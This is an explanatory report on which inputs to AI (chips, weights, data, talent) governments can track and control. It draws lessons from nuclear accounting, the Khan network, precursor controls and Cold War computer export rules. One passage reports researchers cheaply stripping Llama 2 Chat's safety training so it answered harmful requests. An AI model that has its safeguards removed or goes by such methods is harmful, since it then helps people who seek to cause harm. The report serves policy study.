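# Which inputs to dangerous AI can be tracked and controlled

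## What makes an input a chokepoint

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Building them takes physical inputs, such as chips, factories and electricity, as well as algorithms, data and skilled people. A government that fears what such a system could do can regulate its use, as governments do with most products. It can also control the inputs needed to build one, as governments do with nuclear material and the chemicals used to make chemical weapons. The United States began doing this for AI in October 2022, when it barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the machines for making them.

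*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why rules on use may not be enough. A finished model runs on fairly little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every computer that runs one. The harm from a single use, such as designing a new pathogen, can also spread far from where it began. Inputs are hard to control too, because most have innocent uses and many are easy to hide, copy or replace. A chokepoint is an input that is hard to hide, copy or replace, that an actor needs, that few suppliers provide, and that someone can withhold or monitor.

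### How a model is made and run

Nearly all leading systems use deep learning. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, text, images or other data pass through layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. When the model gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt slightly, and it repeats this over a very large body of data. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights.

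The network learns from data. Algorithms set its layout and the method of adjusting it. Computing power, or compute, carries out these instructions, and a model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. People produce all of these inputs and run the project. They design the network, train it on thousands of specialised chips connected in a data centre, and then improve it with further, usually much cheaper training, such as having people grade its answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

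Training produces a file, the model weights, which can be copied like any other file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can use the model without paying to train it again. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training takes thousands or tens of thousands. Serving millions of customers at once takes many more chips than running a single copy, and most AI computing power goes into running models.

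No firm handles every stage of AI production. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network in which "upstream" organisations provide what "downstream" ones need. Nvidia designs chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent the chips out, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on them. The paper's map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and includes about 9,700 organisations. It leaves out private deals, so it gives some idea of how much of the supply chain an outsider can see.

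### Dangerous to whom, and in whose hands

An AI system might justify controls on inputs if it could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or operate outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report also concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since.

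Whether an input is a chokepoint depends on who wants the capability. A state that wants to keep producing its own leading models needs tens of thousands of chips and, in the long run, the factories to make them. A company can rent computing power, and a small group may not need chips on that scale at all if someone else has already published a suitable model. Sastry and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had put online. With $200 and one graphics chip, researchers removed the model's safety training, after which it answered harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. They could do this so cheaply because Meta had already paid to train the model. Controls on chip sales can't prevent a project that small, and controls on published weights do little against a state that can train its own models.

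### Three tests

An input is a chokepoint only if its *traceability* and *concentration* are high and its *substitutability* is low. Traceability is how well an outsider can tell where the input is, who holds it and what they use it for. Concentration is how few firms or countries supply it. Substitutability is how easily an actor can get the same result with another input, supplier or method.

Few organisations can produce the weights of a leading model, and an actor who can't train a comparable model has no ready replacement. But the weights aren't traceable, because a thief can copy the file, leave the original in place, and run the copy almost anywhere. A ban on possession has little effect when nobody can see who has a copy.

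Copper is bulky, and users are slow to replace it. Traders long expected buyers to switch to aluminium once copper cost three times as much, but the price ratio has been above three and a half for most of the past five years without a switch (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). However, copper production is spread across several countries. Chile mines 23% of the world's output, Congo 14% and Peru 12%, so a buyer whom Chile refuses can buy elsewhere.

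Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, which lay in fixed places, and planned to use them against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless, a clear case of substitution that Farrell and Newman (2019) mention in passing in *Weaponised interdependence*.

Substitution is usually partial, though. Industry uses nearly 30% less rare earth per unit than in 2010, according to Akimitsu, but magnets without any rare earths are only about a tenth as strong. Similarly, an actor short of the best AI chips can partly compensate with a larger number of worse chips or a more efficient algorithm. The strength of a chokepoint depends on how much money and time the substitute takes and how much worse it performs.

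### Putting a number on concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Write each supplier's share of the market as a fraction *s*, square the shares, add them up and scale the result:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Suppose three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 3,800. A single supplier would score 10,000, and ten equal suppliers would score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, here about 2.6. US competition agencies treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Because the index squares each firm's share, large suppliers count disproportionately, and the firm with half the market contributes 2,500 of the 3,800 points.

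Statistics often lump small suppliers together. Akimitsu includes such a remainder in the market total but does not square it, so if the last 20% in the example were an unnamed remainder, the score would be 3,400, a lower bound on the true figure. Defining the market badly is a bigger problem, since an index for "metals" would be useless to someone who needs gallium. The score also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. By Akimitsu's figures, the makers of leading AI models score only about 500 as firms but more than 5,000 when grouped by country. An export control, a law that requires a licence to send certain goods or know-how abroad, applies to every firm under the government that issues it. Three suppliers in one country therefore make a tighter chokepoint than the same three under governments that disagree, even though the firm-level index is identical.

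### Losing the supply, or paying more for it

A high index suggests monopoly prices, and for many inputs to AI that is the wrong worry. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of an input and *x* the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = *px*/*C*. When *p* rises by 1%, the bill for that input rises by 1% and the whole cost by θ per cent. In symbols:

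∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = θ

This holds exactly for small changes. After a large price rise, the manufacturer may find ways to use less of the input, so multiplying the rise by the original θ gives an upper limit on the damage.

Losing the supply of an input can do far more harm than a rise in its price. Akimitsu gives the example of a chip that costs $5,000 to make and contains 50 cents' worth of gallium. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would add only $4.50, or 0.09%, to the cost of the chip, but the chip can't be made without gallium. Akimitsu chose gallium because China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, required licences for its export in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

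A manufacturer that would barely notice paying ten times the usual price for gallium can afford to pay that much to a smuggler. Hardware makes up most of the full cost of owning and running AI systems, so a buyer would notice a smuggler's premium on AI chips. A leaky control on chips is therefore worth more than an equally leaky control on gallium.

### Withholding and watching

Farrell and Newman distinguish two things a state can do when goods, money or messages pass through a few central points. It can cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect", or gather information from what passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect". They use "chokepoint" only for denying access, but a government can still benefit from monitoring an input it can't block.

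A state can have one of these powers without the other. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies can use it both to collect information and to exclude a country's banks, as long as they agree. American authorities can require the companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information without asking any ally, but they have no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both authority over the hub and domestic laws that let it act. European privacy law, for example, limits what internet companies may store, and therefore what European governments could learn from them.

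In AI, a ban on chip exports denies access to an input, while a rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers and report very large computing jobs mainly helps a government monitor its use. The two can work against each other, because an actor whom a government cuts off has a strong incentive to find suppliers that the government can't see. Sastry and colleagues warn that chip restrictions strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, and that over time the United States would lose its ability to monitor China's access to chips as well as its ability to block it.

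### The 2024 case for computing power

In the best-known attempt to identify the AI input that is easiest to govern, Sastry and colleagues chose computing power. They argued that compute matters because the amount used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and because models improve predictably at their training task as compute grows. They also argued that governments could control compute because of four properties.

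Large-scale compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a large building with permits and a power supply. Compute is *excludable*, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can use it. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no such procedure for talent. Finally, it is *made by few firms*, with only one at some steps of production. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs, and the finished model, as follows.

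| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, not backed by a measurement for each cell. Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. In their own summary of the work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias for this reason.

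A more serious problem is that the four properties do not include substitutability, or how far an actor can get with less compute. Detectability and quantifiability together come close to traceability, and excludability is whether a holder can refuse access. Sastry and colleagues discuss substitutability only later, among the limits of the approach. They concede that better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans with about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4, and a dangerous biological model might need as little. They also concede that some data centres could be hidden underground, and that seeing a data centre is not enough to tell what its chips are computing.

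One argument for treating compute as a chokepoint is that the frontier keeps moving, and as long as more compute produces more ability, the most capable models will come from the few actors with the most compute. This is a good argument for a government that cares who is ahead. It is much weaker for a government that fears a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help someone make a pathogen, because that level gets cheaper to reach for everyone every year.

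Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), argues that existing rules apply to training, while more and more ability comes afterwards, from letting a model compute for longer on each answer, from software that gives it tools and memory, or from shrinking it to fit consumer machines. Longer computation damages the 2024 argument less than shrinking does, because it still needs chips, often in data centres, so control can shift from the training run to the chips that serve the model. Controls on those chips don't reach a capable model running on a laptop at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that the main policy instruments rely on hardware controls without demonstrating that these are technically feasible.

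Even if controls on compute worked, they could be misused. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the properties that let a government deny compute to a dangerous actor also let governments and companies keep it for themselves. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such controls could entrench authoritarian governments, and they recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing. That exemption protects ordinary users, but it also covers the machines on which a small group would run a small model it had downloaded.

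## What the tracking of uranium, centrifuge parts and drug precursors shows

Before they turned to AI chips, governments spent decades trying to track plutonium and uranium, parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and the ingredients of methamphetamine and chemical weapons. Like chips, most of these goods also have legitimate uses, so governments could seldom just ban them. Some of the tracking has worked for decades, while some failed within months.

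### Balancing the books on plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to obtain. Plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be extracted from the spent fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share (enrichment) takes an industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these materials stay in peaceful use. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

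The checks resemble an audit. The operator of a plant keeps a ledger of what enters and leaves each area. Usually once a year, the operator also measures everything in the area and compares the result with the ledger, while inspectors verify the records and take measurements of their own. The gap between the two is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

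If an area opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should hold 120 kg. If the operator finds only 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Some nuclear material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for these items, and any other figure indicates a mistake or something more serious, such as theft. Powders, liquids and gases have to be measured, and because no measurement is exact, the IAEA expects some MUF even at an honest plant. In some years the MUF is negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

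To judge whether a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into metal parts for a weapon, and 3 to 12 months to do the same with low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have to check plutonium more often.

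### A plant too big to audit

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium, are the hardest places to audit. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is supposed to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). Its completion had still been slipping in September 2026, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its books:

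0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Even this understates the problem, because 80 kg is only one standard deviation of the measurement error. An inspector who raised the alarm at every gap of that size would accuse honest operators all the time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, goes through a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Inspectors set the alarm so that an honest plant triggers it 5% of the time, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For a real loss to trigger it 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is then

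*E* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*

where *σ* is the relative uncertainty and *A* is the plutonium that passes through between two stocktakings. With 1% and 8,000 kg, *E* is 263 kg. Miller's own figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. To detect the loss of 8 kg with yearly stocktaking, the operator would have to cut the uncertainty to 0.03%.

More frequent stocktaking also helps, because less plutonium passes through the plant between counts. Weekly balances would cut *A* to about 154 kg and *E* to about 5 kg on the same assumptions. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would never run. Operators can instead estimate what is in the pipes while the plant works, which brings back some of the uncertainty. A thief could also take small amounts over many months.

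Lyman, a critic of reprocessing, lists cases in which plutonium was missing from the accounts. At a Japanese fuel factory, about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator said most of it was dust stuck inside the equipment, and then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing that equipment. At the nearby Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg, which it revised to 59 kg a few months later. Lyman doesn't report a theft in either case, but the accounts alone couldn't rule one out.

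Nuclear accounting revealed a leak at Britain's Thorp plant, but far too slowly to have stopped a thief. About 190 kg of dissolved plutonium escaped from a pipe, and nobody noticed for eight months. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the plant's nuclear accountants were the first to spot the loss.

Japan's government answers that inspectors have cameras and seals as well as ledgers, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*. That is a fair reply, since a thief has to get past all of them. But a state that meant to cheat would not cooperate, and the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho said their success depended above all on full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator.

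AI chips can be counted one by one, like nuclear fuel assemblies and unlike plutonium in solution, so an inspector's count at a declared data centre should in principle match the records exactly. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres, and nuclear inspections have a worse record with undeclared sites.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. They had seen no sign of it in the accounts for declared material, which left out the important work.

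The IAEA had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was *correct*, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was, and had done much less to check whether it was *complete*. In 1993 it began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check both. It already had the legal authority for some of the new measures, and the need for authority to carry out the rest led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its industry, including uranium mines, which the older agreements left out, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can show traces of undeclared nuclear work, and assess the country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one plant at a time.

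The protocol binds only states that accept it. Lyman adds that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol wouldn't be enough to find every hidden activity. The protocol also lets the IAEA inspect some declared sites less intensively once it concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Lyman thinks this is a mistake, because the declared plants hold the large stocks of plutonium.

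### Centrifuge parts and the Khan network

A secret enrichment plant needs equipment, and states that sell nuclear technology have tried to control it since the 1970s. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, first circulated a "trigger list" in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed with its own in 1978. Exporters may sell listed items only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections. But apart from nuclear material, the lists covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, and many goods used in a centrifuge plant are also useful in ordinary factories. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt a list of such dual-use goods until 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq.

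By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, had been buying centrifuge parts abroad for years. He had also brought centrifuge documents home from a job in the Netherlands. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Pakistan then moved to a faster centrifuge, which left Khan with a surplus of older parts. From the mid-1980s he exported parts through many of the channels he had used to import them. The Dispatch (2021) reports that his network sold equipment and help to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and hid the trade behind shell companies and opaque shipping.

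Libya, the network's biggest customer, ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or making about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* from RUSI, a British defence institute. A factory in Malaysia machined many of them for the network. A control list of finished centrifuge parts is of limited use once the buyer makes the parts itself. A government would also have to control the metal, the machine tools and the drawings, and the metal and machine tools have many more legitimate buyers than centrifuges do.

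Spies exposed the network, not export licensing officers. US intelligence had partly penetrated it by 2000, after many earlier hints had led nowhere. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* recounts that in August 2003 the CIA had access to the Malaysian factory, and satellites followed a shipment from there to Dubai, where the network relabelled it and loaded it onto the *BBC China*, bound for Libya. The authorities removed the cargo at the Italian port of Taranto that October. According to RUSI, it was the fourth shipment from the factory.

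Libya gave up its weapons programme soon after the seizure, which was a great success but came late. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that Iran and Libya had nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants while under comprehensive safeguards, though without the Additional Protocol. Export controls are supposed to slow a buyer down until inspectors or diplomats can act, and in these cases the delay was almost too short. The arrests also left the centrifuge designs in circulation, and the network's engineers still had the knowledge they had gained.

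### Ephedrine as a natural experiment

It is hard to say how fast the nuclear programmes would have advanced without controls. Drug markets provide a much better test of controls, because buyers and sellers respond within weeks and hospitals and police keep records.

Producers of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, usually started at the time with ephedrine or its close relative pseudoephedrine, both common in cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a complex industrial process, and only nine factories in the world did so, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Nine factories of equal size would score only about 1,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, but they are few enough for a government to deal with each one.

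In mid-1995, US authorities cut off a large part of the supply of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated this as a natural experiment, because the effects of a sudden change imposed from outside should show up as a break in the data. They compared California data from before and after the cutoff and found that methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested fell by 55%.

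| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
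| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

Changes this large and abrupt are unlikely to be a coincidence. The recovery is harder to interpret, because other things can change in a drug market over eighteen months. In a later paper, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) acknowledge that studies of this type provide little evidence of how long an effect would have lasted if nothing else had changed. Cunningham and Finlay (2012), in *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, also studied the precursor restrictions of the 1990s and estimated that one of them reduced methamphetamine use by only 4.1%. They measured use from a narrower group of patients, those who had sought treatment themselves, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

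The history of the laws suggests why the effect faded. Congress regulated bulk ephedrine powder in 1988 but left processed forms alone, then extended the rules to ephedrine tablets in 1993. Further laws followed in 1996 and 2000. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded to each law by switching to a source that was still unregulated. Eventually many were using ordinary pharmacy cold medicine.

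Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of this medicine a customer could buy, and most of them required identification. Because the laws took effect at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had one with states that did not yet, and so separate the laws' effect from national trends. This is a stronger research design than studying a single shock. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, and domestic production by about 25%. Consumption did not change measurably, nor did the quality-adjusted price. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about that time.

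The number of methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites discovered by police fell through 2007, then rose again as producers changed their methods, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Drug enforcement figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. The supply was still high and very pure in 2025, and came mostly from Mexico, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025).

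Controls can also change who is in the drug trade. Small producers had dominated the Czech methamphetamine market, but *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime became increasingly involved after the country regulated precursors. It found no clear improvement in public health.

The 1995 action still halved hospital admissions for a few months, which is much more than most drug enforcement achieves. But a government that wants a lasting reduction would have to keep finding new points to control, and each one so far has been closer to the ordinary consumer and more inconvenient for people with colds.

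### The chemical weapons schedules

The drug laws named particular substances and forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). Switching to an unlisted chemical therefore doesn't make a weapon legal.

The convention does list chemicals, in three "schedules", but only to guide inspectors on where to look. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, and their close relatives and precursors. Schedule 2 includes precursors from the last stage of making those weapons. Schedule 3 covers other toxic chemicals and precursors, many of which industry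 uses in bulk. Some entries cover a whole family of related molecules, so a small change to one of them doesn't take it off the list. A 2024 *Handbook on Chemicals* names 2,236 scheduled chemicals.

Companies that handle more than certain amounts of scheduled chemicals must declare their work, and those that handle larger amounts must admit inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention puts the inspection thresholds at 10 kg a year for the most closely watched Schedule 2 chemicals, 1 or 10 tonnes for other Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Declaration thresholds are lower, for example 30 tonnes for producing a Schedule 3 chemical, according to the UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025).

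Thresholds this high let inspectors concentrate on chemical companies, which have fixed addresses and licences they could lose, and leave everyone else alone. But this makes routine inspections poorly suited to finding a small group that works with small amounts. The broad definition makes that group's work illegal but does not make the group easier to find.

### What made a material trackable

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over drug regulators all along the supply chain. Separated plutonium moves between large, licensed plants, and no one has a legitimate reason to keep even a few grams at home. Ephedrine was also made in only a handful of factories, but it ended up in medicines kept in millions of homes. The number of producers is therefore a poor guide to how well a government can track a product after the first sale. AI chips fall in between, since few companies make them but many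 firms, universities and individuals own them.

A physical signature also makes an input easier to track, provided that inspectors are allowed to look for it. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive and leave traces that a laboratory can identify. Iraq's uranium left such traces too, but before 1991 inspectors mostly looked at the sites Iraq had declared. Most centrifuge parts have no such signature, since each one could belong to some other machine. The pattern of its dealings exposed the Khan network, but it took years of intelligence work to see that pattern.

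The amount that must go missing to create a danger matters just as much. At Rokkasho, that amount is 8 kg, which would be 0.1% of a year's plutonium, a far smaller share than the accounts can detect. For AI chips, the amount depends on what a government wants to prevent. A tracking system meant to detect the training of a leading model could miss a few hundred chips and still work. A system meant to detect someone running a single copy of a stolen model would need much more accurate accounts.

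## What earlier controls on computers and electronics show

Controls on computers and electronics are a closer precedent for AI chips than controls on nuclear material because, like AI chips, these goods become outdated and ordinary companies buy them in huge numbers. A computer that was the best in the world a decade ago may now be scrap, whereas plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1960. Western governments restricted exports of these goods to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, to a longer list of countries in the 1990s, and to Russia after 2022.

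### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed good to one of these countries needed every other member's consent.

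In practice, CoCom was much weaker than this veto suggests. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that CoCom had no treaty behind it, its decisions were not binding, and it could not punish members that ignored them. It had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Each government policed its own exporters and decided whether to bring a sale to the committee.

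In 1976 an American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first. It relented because France offered similar presses, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had already exported theirs without asking. CoCom still rejected the American sale, because France never admitted to its own.

Members also stood to lose different amounts of trade. Trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions for years because it feared that pressure would break up CoCom.

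### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring in the US Navy that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers needed more precisely cut blades, and CoCom restricted exports of the machines that could cut them. To get these machines, a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading firm, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

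King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million, and four smaller ones in 1983 for $10.7 million. CoCom's rules barred the export of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. The 1981 machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that they had two and were for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that steered the machines and told its own government that they were for the less capable model. Both governments approved the exports.

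Each of the 1981 machines stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. They were very easy to see, but the companies got them out of Japan by changing the description on a form.

When several members make the same good, a buyer needs to find only one careless licensing office, however strict the others are. In this case the Soviet Union needed goods from two countries, so two offices had a chance to stop the sale. But both relied on the exporter's word and accepted the same false story.

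Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Either way, CoCom's own procedures did not catch the sales. The Christian Science Monitor reported that lawyers investigating for Toshiba concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised them.

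Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, over three times the value of the sales. A Tokyo court also convicted the company and two executives, but only over parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. By then the machines had been running in Leningrad for years. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy vary too widely to be reliable, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

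There is some evidence that CoCom worked despite one bad leak. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) cites the dismal state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989 as a sign of its effect, though central planning could also explain much of this. Better evidence comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which reports few known cases of communist states covertly obtaining and using Western supercomputers. These machines were huge and rare, and until the 1980s nearly all came from one country.

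### Putting a number on a supercomputer

Japan became a serious competitor in supercomputers in the early 1980s, so in 1984 the United States agreed with it on joint rules for selling them. For seven years the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a measure called "composite theoretical performance", expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it mainly from how fast a machine's processors worked and how many bits they handled at once. The present US measure for AI chips, total processing performance, closely resembles it, multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

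Once the controls used a performance threshold, officials no longer had to name every new model, but they had to keep raising the threshold. The table shows the main changes. The figures until 1994 are the ratings at which a machine counted as a supercomputer, and those from 1996 are the ratings above which a sale to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Year announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
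|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| 2000 (August) | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the rating that counted as a supercomputer in 1991.

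The alliance behind the controls was loosening as well. CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries the controls should target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives members no veto over each other's exports. Members tell each other about sales and refusals, but one may sell what another has just refused to sell.

### When a threshold can hold

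The US government commissioned Goodman and colleagues to find out where to set the threshold for control. They began from three premises: some important military problems require a powerful computer, at least one hostile country could make use of one, and the computers have features that let governments control them. If either of the first two is false, the controls have no purpose, and if the third is false, governments can't enforce them.

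The premises translate into a range of workable thresholds. Let *U* be the rating of the most powerful machine that governments can't realistically control, and *D* the rating of the best machine that the countries of concern already have. The lower limit is whichever is greater:

*L* = max(*U*, *D*)

Each military application also has a minimum rating below which it is useless, for instance because a missile-defence calculation would finish after the missile had landed. Let *R* be the smallest of these minimums that lies above *L*. A sensible threshold *T* then satisfies

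*L* ≤ *T* < *R*

Below *L*, the government burdens its own exporters without stopping anyone. Above *R*, it gives away an application that it could have protected.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of applications, mostly weapons research, began at about 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The gap between *L* and these applications was wide enough for controls to work, but they expected *L* to pass 7,500 by 1997 and 16,000 before 2000. Once *L* passes the minimum an application needs, the control permanently stops working for that application. Better algorithms also lower the minimum for a given task, which is a problem for AI training thresholds too. Only new and more demanding applications can reopen the gap.

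The applications that matter vary by country. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) summarises a Department of Energy study of the nuclear case, which found that China stood to gain the most from better computers, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. Russia stood to gain less because it already had so much test data. A new nuclear state would build a simple bomb, and personal computers were good enough for that, so no export threshold could have slowed its calculations.

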